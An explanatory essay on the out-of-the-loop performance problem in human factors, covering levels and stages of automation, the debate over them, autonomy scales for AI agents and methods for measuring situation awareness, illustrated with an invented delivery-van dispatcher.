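# The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Levels of Automation

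## The operator who approves a machine's plans

When a machine does a job and a person only watches over it, the person tends to lose some of the ability to notice failures promptly and to resume the work by hand well. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. It became prominent in aviation and in process control, the running of refineries and power plants. Researchers now also study it in cars and AI systems.

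*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four out-of-the-loop problems: operators fail to see changes that call for intervention, trust the computer too much, lose track of what the system is doing, and forget how to run it themselves. One of its examples is the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which only one person aboard survived. The crew had not set the wing flaps and slats for take-off, the automatic system that should have warned them failed, and they did not check by hand.

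### Supervisory control

The out-of-the-loop problem usually arises in supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a computer runs the process. Supervisory control grew out of remote handling. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Goertz's group at Argonne National Laboratory developed mechanical arms around 1945 that copied an operator's hand movements, so that a person outside a sealed "hot cell" could handle radioactive material inside it. Electric and hydraulic drives and closed-circuit television soon let the operator work from any distance.

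By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how hard it is to steer a distant arm or vehicle when the picture comes back late, and the Surveyor lunar craft showed the same on a real mission. An operator facing this delay can move a little, stop, wait to see what happened, and move again. If the arm also pushes back continuously on the operator's hand, the delayed force makes the whole system unstable.

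In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed a way around the transmission delay. The person sends an instruction instead of steering, and a computer at the far end carries it out, correcting its movements from its own sensors. Those corrections happen locally, so the delay matters much less. The arrangement also helps when there is no delay but an arm has to react faster than a distant person can, for instance to avoid dropping something. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied the idea to underwater vehicles and set out the ten-level scale of automation that later researchers kept revising.

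Nothing in the idea requires the machine to be far away. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a National Research Council workshop, applied it to aircraft, ships, power generation, chemical plants and factory robots. They compared the operator to a manager with a staff. The manager gives general directions, the staff work out the details, and summaries come back up. In the workshop's account the human supervisor goes through a cycle of five activities:

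- planning what the computer should do
- instructing it
- monitoring it and making small adjustments
- intervening when something goes wrong
- learning from the result in order to plan better

A lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button is doing a very small version of the fourth.

The report also identified a drawback of working through a staff. The person at the top sees little of what happens at the lower levels. This separation is efficient in normal operation, but when something abnormal happens, the supervisor can have great difficulty working out the state of the system.

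Under plan approval, the machine makes the plan and carries it out only after a person accepts it. The person still sets the goals, monitors and can intervene, but no longer does the planning and instructs the machine only by accepting or rejecting its plan. Kaber and Endsley called someone in roughly this position a "passive information processor", whose task is to understand what another controller is doing and to accept or reject it. They counted this role, along with supervising and monitoring, as a form of out-of-the-loop work.

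### Who acts and who knows

Whether they were right to do so depends on what "the loop" means, and the word has two senses. In engineering it means a control loop, in which sensors measure the state of a process, a controller decides on a correction, actuators apply it, and the sensors measure again. In ordinary speech it means an information loop. A colleague who asks to be kept in the loop wants information and does not expect to do anything. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) separates the two and argues that the phrase "human in the loop" blurs them. A company can truthfully say that a person receives the output of its decision system and leave the impression that the person controls it. Whether an operator controls a process and whether they are informed about it are therefore separate questions.

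The confusion is not confined to marketing. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, report the work of a group of researchers, carmakers and government specialists from Europe, North America and Japan, who found that they disagreed among themselves at a basic level about what the loop was. They settled on definitions that use both questions:

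- **In the loop:** the driver physically controls the vehicle and monitors the driving situation.
- **On the loop:** the driver does not physically control the vehicle but does monitor the situation.
- **Out of the loop:** the driver does not monitor the situation, with or without physical control.

A driver whose mind is wandering is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Monitoring, in this sense, requires the driver to understand what is going on and how it will develop. This makes it close to situation awareness, the field's term for perceiving the relevant facts, understanding their meaning and projecting what comes next. The group also treated the three positions as regions on a continuum, because a car can share the steering with its driver to varying degrees.

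Kaber and Endsley classify anyone who accepts or rejects a computer's actions as out of the loop, based on the role alone. Merat and colleagues' definitions can be applied outside cars by taking "physical control" to mean acting directly on the process. Under those definitions, an approver is on the loop if they follow the situation and out of the loop if they click "accept" without looking. The second usage suits plan approval better because it doesn't assume what a given approver knows, which is the point in dispute.

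Plan approval also has a feature that the driving definitions do not cover. An automated car keeps going unless the driver steps in, whereas a plan is not carried out until the operator approves it. This keeps the operator in the control loop and gives them a chance to look at each plan, but it does not give them the knowledge needed to judge it.

Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, describes a real job of roughly this kind. Barshi, who studies skilled performance at NASA's Ames Research Center, writes that airline dispatchers increasingly rely on neural-network programs for their flight plans. The programs weigh winds, aircraft weight, traffic, landing slots, crew hours and passengers' connections, and dispatchers mostly can't see how they work. He thinks this puts the dispatcher out of the loop. His account is an observation in a magazine article, without measurements, so it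 is evidence that such jobs exist, but not much evidence of how well people do them.

Barshi calls being on the loop "the tricky one". A person in direct control stays aware of what is happening without trying, and a person with no responsibility for the outcome can ignore the machine, but a supervisor on the loop has little to do for long stretches and must still be ready to step in at once. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) expects the same problem with AI systems. It assumes that supervisors' attention will be elsewhere during normal operation, and it calls for research on how people on the loop can keep or regain awareness.

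### An invented dispatcher

In an invented example, a dispatcher supervises ten electric delivery vans. A computer planner reads each van's position, remaining parcels and battery level, and every ten minutes it proposes a new schedule of which van delivers which parcels, and in what order. Each round of reading the current state, making a plan and submitting it is a replanning cycle. The dispatcher accepts or rejects each proposed schedule. If she rejects it, the vans keep to the old one.

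In most cycles the planner's schedule is good, but in one it uses an outdated battery reading. Van 7 stopped reporting its charge some time ago, and the last recorded figure is 60 percent, while the true figure is 25 percent. The planner assigns the van a trip to the far side of town that will use 40 percent. The trip looks feasible from the recorded charge, but it will leave the van stranded.

The vans send readings to the planner and receive instructions back once the dispatcher approves them, so this is a control loop in the engineer's sense. The information loop is whatever she knows about the vans. The schedule looks right, since every parcel has a van and every van appears to have enough charge, and the planner's arithmetic is correct. To see the fault, she has to know something that is not in the plan, such as how old the reading is or that van 7 has been climbing hills all morning.

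### Three abilities

The dispatcher needs three abilities to be in control, and having one does not guarantee the others.

The operator has to catch the bad plan and refuse it before the van leaves. She has to understand what went wrong, tracing the trouble to a dead battery sensor rather than, say, a badly drawn map. And she has to be able to take over, scheduling the vans by hand until the planner has good data again. Kaber and Endsley describe failures of all three kinds. Operators outside the control loop are often slower to respond to a malfunction, they may not know which corrective action will steady the system, and they may have lost the manual skill to carry it out. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, likewise list detecting a system failure and understanding the system's state as separate difficulties.

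A dispatcher can have one of these abilities and lack another. She might reject the schedule because a trip across town for van 7 looks odd, without realizing that the battery is the reason. Ten minutes later the planner, still working from the old reading, may send her the same trip again. Or she might accept the schedule and see at once what went wrong when the stranded driver contacts her, too late to prevent it. Or she might spot the stale reading straight away and reject the plan, but be unable to work out routes for ten vans in her head while drivers wait for instructions.

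Counting how many bad recommendations people accept measures how well they catch errors, while switching off the automation and timing their recovery measures how quickly they can take over. A good result on one measure does not prove that people would do well on the other.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on an operator to approve a machine's plans comes from a broader worry that the more advanced automation becomes, the more depends on the person left to deal with its failures. Lisanne Bainbridge gave the most famous statement of this worry in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation."

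1. **An approver does not choose the action.** The planner generates the schedule and settles on it, and the dispatcher sees one finished candidate. How far this holds depends on the software. If she can edit a schedule, or set the priorities that the planner works from, she does some of the choosing after all.
2. **Not choosing lowers understanding of the system's state.** To build a schedule herself, the dispatcher would have to look up where the vans are and how much charge each has left. To accept one, she need not look up anything. The premise says that this difference leaves her knowing less about the vans.
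3. **Lower understanding lets bad plans through.** To refuse van 7's trip she needs something to set against it, and the less she knows about van 7, the less she has.
4. **It also makes takeover slower or worse.** When she has to schedule by hand, she must first reconstruct the state of ten vans that she has not been following.

If all four hold, a dispatcher who only approves plans will catch fewer bad ones than a dispatcher who knows the vans from scheduling them, and will do worse when the planner fails. It does not follow that she will deliver fewer parcels on an ordinary day, because the planner may well schedule better than a dispatcher nearly all the time.

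The predictions about bad plans and about takeover both depend on the claim that not choosing lowers an operator's understanding, which is the claim its proponents make most cautiously. Kaber and Endsley wrote that an operator's awareness "may be reduced" by removal from the control loop, and they were writing about many kinds of automation, including systems that ask for no approval. Reading a plan closely enough to judge it is a mental task, and it could keep a person better informed than watching a gauge does. Merat and colleagues, writing about cars, said that the link from reduced control to poor intervention was commonly suggested but still lacked concrete evidence.

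Approvers could also miss bad plans or recover slowly for other reasons. A dispatcher may know how the vans are doing and still approve a bad plan because the last two hundred were fine and she has stopped checking. She may know where every van is and schedule badly by hand because she has not done it for a year. Kaber and Endsley list over-trust and the loss of manual skill as consequences of automation separate from the loss of awareness. An experiment in which approvers fail in these ways therefore confirms the argument only if it also shows that they understood less because they had not chosen the plans themselves.

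## Levels, stages and degrees of automation

The first premise, that an approver does not choose the action, seems to describe plan approval. How much of the work plan approval leaves to the planner depends on which parts one counts, and human-factors researchers have divided the work in several ways. The oldest scheme has ten levels of automation for a single decision.

### Ten levels for one decision

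In the 1970s, people commonly talked as if a system was either automated or not. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter this idea. A level of automation is how much of a given task, usually decision-making, the machine does rather than the person. According to Kaber and Endsley, each level of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale assigns a few functions to the person or the computer: getting the options, selecting one, starting the action, approving it, and telling the other party about it.

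Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed a revised version in 2000. The table gives both in paraphrase.

| Level | 1978 report | 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
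| 3 | The computer works out the options and recommends one, which the person may ignore | The computer cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
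| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person early enough to stop it comfortably | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The computer acts, then always reports |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The computer acts and reports only if the person asks |
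| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report | The computer acts and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

The 1978 and 2000 scales differ most at the lowest levels. At level 1 of the 1978 scale, a computer already carries out what the person has decided, which makes sense for underwater vehicles, where a remote machine does the physical work. The 2000 scale starts with a person who has no machine help. The recommendation at level 3 in 1978 is closer to level 4 in 2000, so a citation of "level 3" is ambiguous unless it names the version. The wording of level 6 also changed, from giving the person ample warning to setting a deadline.

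Plan approval is level 5 in both. On either side of it are arrangements that look similar and behave differently when the person's attention lapses. Suppose the dispatcher takes a long phone call and misses a whole replanning cycle:

- If the planner offers a list of schedules (level 2), nothing new happens until she picks one.
- If it asks for approval of one schedule (level 5), the vans keep to the old one.
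- If it gives her three minutes to object (level 6), van 7 leaves on its impossible trip while she is still talking.

The last two are management by consent, where the machine may act only after the person agrees, and management by exception, where it acts unless the person objects.

The list differs more from the other two when she is paying attention. She has to find a reason to prefer one of the five schedules, and if van 7 crosses town in three of them and stays close to the depot in two, the difference may make her ask about its battery. With a single schedule, she can only compare it with the plan already running. But a list won't help her if the planner built all five schedules on the same outdated battery reading and sent van 7 across town in every one.

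### Four stages

The ten levels say nothing about who reads the battery gauges. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with this by dividing the work into four classes of function, now usually called stages of automation:

1. **Information acquisition:** gathering and filtering data. The planner collects each van's position, parcels and last recorded charge.
2. **Information analysis:** working out what the data mean. From a charge of 60 percent and a trip that needs 40, the planner concludes that van 7 can make it.
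3. **Decision and action selection:** settling what to do. The planner picks a schedule.
4. **Action implementation:** doing it. The planner sends the vans their instructions.

Each stage can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. For example, a doctor might let a computer make the diagnosis but choose the treatment herself.

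The ten levels in the 2000 table, which MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reproduces, apply only to decision and action selection, according to the table's title. "Level 5" therefore describes the dispatcher's planner only at that stage. Her trouble with van 7 begins earlier, with an old reading at the acquisition stage and an analysis that treats the reading as current, but she has a say only at selection.

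The model was also a design tool. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They put the effects on the human operator first among the criteria, ahead of reliability and the consequences of a wrong action, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new work of coordinating with the machine. This matters for approval, because a dispatcher who used to write her own schedules now has to read and judge ones she did not write.

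### Endsley and Kaber's combinations

Endsley and Kaber split control work into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. They meant this scheme to apply to piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and remote handling, where operators have several goals and many tasks to handle in little time.

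| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
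| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Choosing from a computer's list is level 7, the rigid system. Plan approval is harder to place, because Endsley and Kaber dropped Sheridan and Verplank's separate approving function. If accepting a schedule counts as a share in selecting it, the dispatcher is nearest to level 6, blended decision making, although she generates no options. If accepting is only a form of monitoring, she is at level 9, which they call "supervisory control", a much narrower use of the term than Sheridan's. Premise 1 supports level 9. A dispatcher who can edit the schedule or pick another fits level 6 better than one who can only accept it.

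The numbers in this scheme are also a doubtful ranking. From level 7 to level 8, the computer takes over selecting an option, but the person regains a role in generating options. Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels on thirty university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. Students eliminated the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped carry out the person's choices, and fewer at the levels where person and computer shared the job of generating a strategy. The researchers suspected that this extra role overloaded people. Who selected the option made little difference, since students at level 7, who chose among the computer's options, did about as well as students at level 9, where the computer chose.

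*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents the taxonomy more fully and reports a result that is hard to reconcile with the second premise, that not choosing lowers understanding. When the computer did the selecting, operators reported less workload and showed higher situation awareness. A short game with students differs greatly from work in a dispatch office, and the boxes on its screen had nothing like a hidden battery. Still, anyone who thinks operators must understand less when they stop choosing has to explain this result.

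### Degree of automation

Researchers who want to compare experiments need some way to call one system more automated than another when the systems differ in both level and stage. Onnasch and colleagues faced this in 2014, when they pooled 18 experiments to see whether more automation improves performance while it works and worsens it when it fails. They used the term degree of automation for a ranking that combines level and stage, and built it on three postulates. With everything else equal:

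1. A higher level at the same stage is more automation.
2. A later stage is more automation.
3. It follows that higher levels across a greater number of stages are more automation.

Suppose each stage can be manual or automated at a low or high level. By the first postulate, a planner that analyses battery data at a high level has a higher degree of automation than one that analyses it at a low level. By the second, a program that automates selection at a high level has a higher degree than one that automates analysis at a high level. A system automated at both a later stage and a higher level than another also has a higher degree.

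The postulates do not settle which of two systems is more automated when one works at a later stage and the other at a higher level. Suppose program A calculates each van's remaining range entirely by itself and leaves all scheduling to the dispatcher. Program B leaves the range calculations to her and offers a long list of possible schedules, which is a low level of help with selecting one. B automates a later stage than A, but at a lower level.

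The postulates don't determine whether program A or program B scores higher. If each step up in level is worth *a* points at the analysis stage and *s* points at the selection stage, with manual at zero, low at one step and high at two, then A scores 2*a* and B scores *s*. The second postulate requires a later stage to count for more at the same level, so *s* must be larger than *a*. Both *s* = 1.5*a* and *s* = 3*a* satisfy the postulates, but A scores higher in the first case and B in the second.

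Choosing between A and B would require measuring levels and stages in a common unit, and Onnasch and colleagues had no confidence that anyone had done this or could. They never had to rank such a pair, because none of their 18 experiments compared one. Designers do face this choice, since a dispatch company with money for one improvement may well be deciding between the two.

### Two planners that both ask

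The dispatcher might now have a choice of two planners. Each chooses a schedule, presents it and waits for her approval. The first also shows a table of raw data: every van's position, parcel count, last recorded charge and the time of that reading. The second shows a summary it generated, "10 vans assigned, all trips within range".

Both planners are at level 5 on either edition of the ten-level scale. The second has a higher degree of automation because it also filters and interprets the data for her and is otherwise the same. The first leaves her more work, since she has to notice for herself that van 7's reading is three hours old. That difference matters for her even if, as one could object, both planners collect and analyse the data for their own use and differ only in what they show on the screen.

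Premise 1 holds for both planners, but it omits that the second also determines which facts the dispatcher can use to judge the schedule. Its summary and schedule agree because they rest on the same old reading, yet this looks like confirmation. To reject the schedule, the dispatcher needs a reason from outside the system, such as a call from the driver.

Raw data may not be the answer. Ten vans with four figures each give the dispatcher forty figures to check in a ten-minute cycle, or fifteen seconds for each if she does nothing else. If she never opens the table, she is no better off with the first planner than with the second. A good summary could help her more than the table by putting "van 7: no reading since 9:40" at the top of the screen, but only if its designer foresaw that readings go stale. Otherwise, the filter hides the fault.

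So being the approver doesn't determine how much a person understands. Whether she understands less because she didn't choose the plan also depends on the two earlier stages, where plan-approval systems can differ a great deal.

### The dispute over levels

Two such different planners can be assigned the same level, which invites the complaint that levels leave out what matters. Researchers debated this complaint in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with an article by Kaber, who had helped build one of the main taxonomies and now questioned the assumptions behind such frameworks. He worried that single experiments gave inconsistent results and that the models did not describe how operators of complex systems behave. He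 wanted to fix the models by defining finer-grained levels and specifying how people respond to each.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control, thought the framework could not be repaired. They raised two kinds of objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

One criticism of levels of automation is that they predict little in complex work. Researchers who re-examined the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues analyzed found that only four had participants who were not students. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance rose in one of these four, fell in another, and showed no reliable trend in the other two. The researchers' own simulator study with licensed nuclear operators also found no trend in routine performance. They allow that levels may give useful predictions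 for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but they see no reason to apply them to a control room.

Four studies are a small sample, and "no reliable trend" in a small experiment is weak evidence that automation had no effect. In one of the four, military personnel worked on tasks outside their expertise. But the re-reading does show that the case for levels in professional work was weak. That is enough to support the argument, because anyone who wants to use the ranking to design a nuclear plant has to show that it applies there.

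The other objection is that a single scale hides how the parts of a system depend on one another and on the person. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which reported that several airlines had based their automation policies on a strict hierarchy of levels but dropped it after some experience. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system separately and in many combinations, which cannot be ranked from less to more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning had seen the same problem in process plants, where automatic protections, controllers and scripts are interconnected.

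They add an anecdote from a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling. A chief software architect who had reviewed both ten-level scales with his technical section asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. The lack of response is poor evidence about the theory itself, but it does suggest that the theory had not reached the people it was meant for.

Interdependence matters for teams as well. While developing concepts for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and his colleagues had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represents them all, and whether an exchange between a machine and one crew member should be open to the rest of the crew. Research on levels gave them no guidance on either question. Using levels leads designers to vary one setting and measure the effect on performance and workload,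 which Jamieson and Skraaning think narrows the range of designs considered.

Kaber, as they report it, argued in defence that levels are convenient for designers, and that researchers should be slow to discard the best model they have before a replacement exists. He also noted that SAE International, the engineering standards body, had adopted a levels scheme for driving automation. His critics answered that a convenient model that predicts poorly is a risk in safety-critical design, and that the lack of an alternative does not make a theory true. They added that the SAE scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, both of which intervene in driving.

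Others defended levels of automation but claimed less for them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that some of Kaber's worries could be met by simplifying the model of how benefits trade off against drawbacks, and others by elaborating it. Endsley also keeps levels, but the slides *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* treat the level of autonomy as one of several choices a designer makes, along with which function to automate and when. On that view, the failure of levels to predict everything is not a serious objection to them.

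Sheridan retreated furthest: Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying in 2018 that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and as criticising the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated cars as ill suited to their context. This deflects the criticism that the scale failed to guide design, but it is hard to reconcile with the model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered in 2000 as a basis for deciding what to automate.

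Shneiderman (2020) would replace the ten-level ladder with two axes, one for automation and another for human control, so that a system can be high on both. The ladder doesn't allow this, because each higher level shifts control from the person to the computer. The dispatcher's planner illustrates why the second axis might be useful. If it had a button that let her move a single trip from van 7 to van 4, she would gain control and the planner would still do all the work it did before.

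For plan approval, the critics seem right that levels of automation predict operator performance poorly, but too harsh about their use as descriptions. If we know a system is at level 5, we know what happens while the operator is on the phone, but not how likely she is to catch a bad schedule when she hangs up.

### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Researchers have also applied levels of automation to AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, names five levels after the user's role.

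| Level | User's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user directs every action and the agent acts on command |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together; the user can change the agent's work or take over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval |
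| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and press an emergency off switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these levels to sort agents by risk, traces the idea of graduated automation back to Sheridan and Verplank. Their 1978 scale and this one both have a single sequence of levels, with higher levels leaving more to the machine. Both also include a level for human approval, which is level 5 of ten in the 1978 scale and L4 of five in this one.

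Feng and colleagues, however, grade a whole working relationship, whereas Sheridan and Verplank graded a single decision. An approver at L4 does not approve every action. If a coding agent takes two hundred actions in an afternoon and stops for permission at four of them, those four are at level 5 on the 1978 scale. The other 196 are at level 7 or above, because the agent took them without waiting for approval. The dispatcher could also be called an approver, but rules on every schedule.

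The user may set the conditions for asking before the agent starts, but during the work the agent is largely responsible for recognising when one applies. If an L4 agent fails to recognise a risk, it does not bring the decision to the user for approval. It therefore withholds more than the second planner did, which left the evidence about van 7 out of its one-line summary but still showed the dispatcher the schedule.

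The new scale drops several older distinctions. It has no level for the time-limited veto. Levels 7 to 9 of the 1978 scale separate a machine that always reports from one that reports when asked or when it decides to, and only the logs at L5 remain of that distinction. The new scale also omits the four stages, so the label "approver" doesn't show whether the user sees the agent's evidence or only its account of the evidence. However, it covers how a person steps in, which the 1978 levels do not grade. L2 provides for transfers of control in both directions and a shared record of progress.

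*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a different scale for agents, which separates an agent's autonomy from its permissions, so that an agent may be permitted to take part in an action but not to take it alone. At level A2, the agent can take a consequential action only after the required human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation. At A3, it acts by itself within set bounds. A2 is much closer to the dispatcher's position than L4 is, though A2's confirmation need not come from a person.

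Scales can mislead readers by using the same word for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which presents several scales side by side, includes one in which the AI is the consultant and speaks when a person calls on it, and another in which the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. A third scale starts by counting how many kinds of task the system can do, which measures breadth and has little to do with who decides.

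This matters because people have begun to base rules on the labels. The TrustX framework requires stricter governance controls at higher autonomy levels. It thus uses the levels to decide how much care a system needs, which is close to the prescriptive use that Sheridan disowned for cars. Two L4 agents could get the same controls even if one shows its evidence with each approval request and the other shows only a sentence and a button. Feng and colleagues list how to keep users from disengaging, and their approvals from becoming meaningless, among the open questions for L4.

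## Situation awareness and how it is measured

The second premise of the argument against relying on approvers is that people who do not choose the action understand less about the state of the system. To test this, researchers have to measure understanding, and in human factors they usually measure situation awareness.

### Three levels

The usual definition of situation awareness comes from Endsley, who restated it in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society. She divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving things "within a volume of time and space", level 2 is understanding them, and level 3 is projecting them into the near future. These levels are unrelated to levels of automation.

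Suppose it is 12:40 and the planner has just proposed the schedule that sends van 7 across town. At level 1, the dispatcher knows that van 7's charge was 60 percent when last recorded, at 9:40.

At level 2, she works out what those facts mean for her job. The van has been climbing hills for three hours since the reading, and vans doing this use about 12 percentage points of charge an hour. The true charge is therefore probably near 25 percent, and the planner is using an outdated figure.

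At level 3, she foresees that if she accepts, the van will stop a little over three-fifths of the way through the trip, since the trip needs 40 points.

In real accidents, operators can have one level of situation awareness without another. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, entered "R" into the navigation computer to select a beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R stood for a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. Then they turned back, still descending, and hit a mountain. By Endsley's account they knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they knew how close the terrain was. Their display showed their lateral path clearly but did not show terrain. This account of what they knew is an inference, because nobody could question them afterwards.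 That is one reason researchers prefer to question operators in a simulator.

### Attention, workload, trust and general knowledge

Endsley treats attention as one of the processes that produce situation awareness. A dispatcher can look straight at "9:40" on her screen without taking it in, or know about van 7 without looking because the driver has just phoned.

Workload is the mental effort that a job demands. Too much can reduce situation awareness, but the two can vary separately. For example, a dispatcher on a quiet afternoon may have almost nothing to do and still not know where the vans are.

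A dispatcher's trust in the planner is her willingness to rely on it. Trust affects how often she checks, and so what she knows, but she may trust the planner and still know that one of its readings is old.

General knowledge is harder to separate from situation awareness. A dispatcher can learn in training that the planner uses a van's last recorded charge when the van stops reporting, because this is always true. Knowing that van 7 has stopped reporting today is situation awareness. Endsley calls the general knowledge a mental model and gives it a large part in levels 2 and 3, since a person needs some idea of how the system works to understand what a reading means. Two dispatchers with different mental models can therefore read the same table and understand it differently.

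### Stopping the simulation

Endsley's own method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measuring tools, and recommended SAGAT as the best current practice. Drawing on published protocols, they describe how to run it:

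1. The researcher analyses the job to find out what the operator needs to know, and writes questions about it.
2. The operator practises in three to five training trials, then works in a simulation.
3. At a random moment, at least three minutes in, the researcher freezes the simulation and blanks the displays.
4. The operator answers about 10 to 15 questions on the state of things at that moment, covering all three levels. The pause lasts no more than two minutes.
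5. The simulation resumes. The researcher freezes it at least once or twice more, at random, with three to six minutes between freezes.
6. The researcher scores the answers against the true state at each freeze, and keeps the three levels apart.

Because the screen is blank during a freeze, operators have to answer from what they already know. The random timing stops them from memorising figures just before a freeze. For approvers, the most interesting moment is just after they click "accept", but if a researcher always froze the simulation then, they would learn to expect it. Some of the freezes therefore have to come at other points in the cycle.

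When situation awareness is measured by asking questions, the quality of the result depends on the questions. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a 2021 review, lists Endsley's requirements for them. Each question should be relevant, clear and objective, and its answer should be easy to mark right or wrong.

### Six questions for two dispatchers

Two hypothetical dispatchers, Ruth and Owen, work the same simulated shift with the planner that shows them the raw data. At 12:42, before either has decided whether to accept the schedule, the screens go blank.

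| Level | Question | True answer | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is van 7's last recorded charge? | 60 percent | 60 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 | When did van 7 last report its charge? | 9:40 | 9:40 | 10:15 |
| 2 | Which vans' charge readings are too old to plan with? | Van 7 | None | Van 7 |
| 2 | Which van is furthest behind with its deliveries? | Van 3 | Van 3 | Van 3 |
| 3 | Under the proposed schedule, which vans will run out of charge on the road? | Van 7 | None | Van 7 |
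| 3 | Which van will be back at the depot first? | Van 2 | Van 2 | Van 2 |

Ruth perceived both values exactly. She subtracted 40 from 60 and concluded that there were 20 points to spare, but she did not consider how much charge the van had used in three hours of driving in the hills. Owen has both figures wrong, but he can foresee the problem because he knows that the reading is from mid-morning and that the van has been out since.

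Each of them gets four answers out of six. The total hides the difference between a dispatcher who is about to strand a van and one who has a reason to refuse the plan, which is why Moens and colleagues advise against adding scores across levels. (A real test would need many more questions, freezes and people than this. Owen could have named van 7 by luck.)

Scoring can also overstate awareness. If Owen had answered that vans 2, 4, 7 and 9 would all run out, a marker looking only for "van 7" would give him full credit for a vague worry. Saner and three colleagues (2009), who studied a military rescue exercise, suggested that many scoring methods inflate awareness in a similar way because they do not account for errors both in what people think is relevant and in what they believe about it.

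Measuring situation awareness also requires a standard to compare it against. In *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the conference proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley (1995), Charles Billings used Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could get from the available information, and actual awareness is what the operator has. Billings thought that a gap between actual and attainable awareness pointed to poorly presented information or poor training, and that a gap between attainable and ideal awareness usually meant that the operator could not get the information in a usable form.

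Ruth's gap is of the first kind, since the time of the reading was on her screen. If she had used the planner that shows only "10 vans assigned, all trips within range", the same wrong answers would show a different kind of gap, because nothing on that screen could have corrected her. A researcher can't tell the two cases apart from a low score without also checking what the display showed.

### Asking during the work, or afterwards

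The main alternative to freezing the task is the real-time probe, best known from the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). The researcher asks one question at a time while the work continues and the displays stay on, and records both the accuracy of the answer and how long it takes. The operator may delay a question until a better moment. An operator asked "When did van 7 last report?" could look it up, so the method gives credit for knowing where to find a fact. This is arguably closer to real work, where operators don't have to memorize everything on their displays.

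Moens and colleagues report that SPAM scores correlate with workload, so a slow answer may only mean that the operator is busy. SPAM's questions worsened performance or workload in six of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies of SAGAT found such an effect. It is still unclear whether SAGAT's questions change awareness itself, since they can act as reminders. After the question about old readings, Ruth will probably check the times in the next cycle, so her scores at later freezes would overstate her usual awareness.

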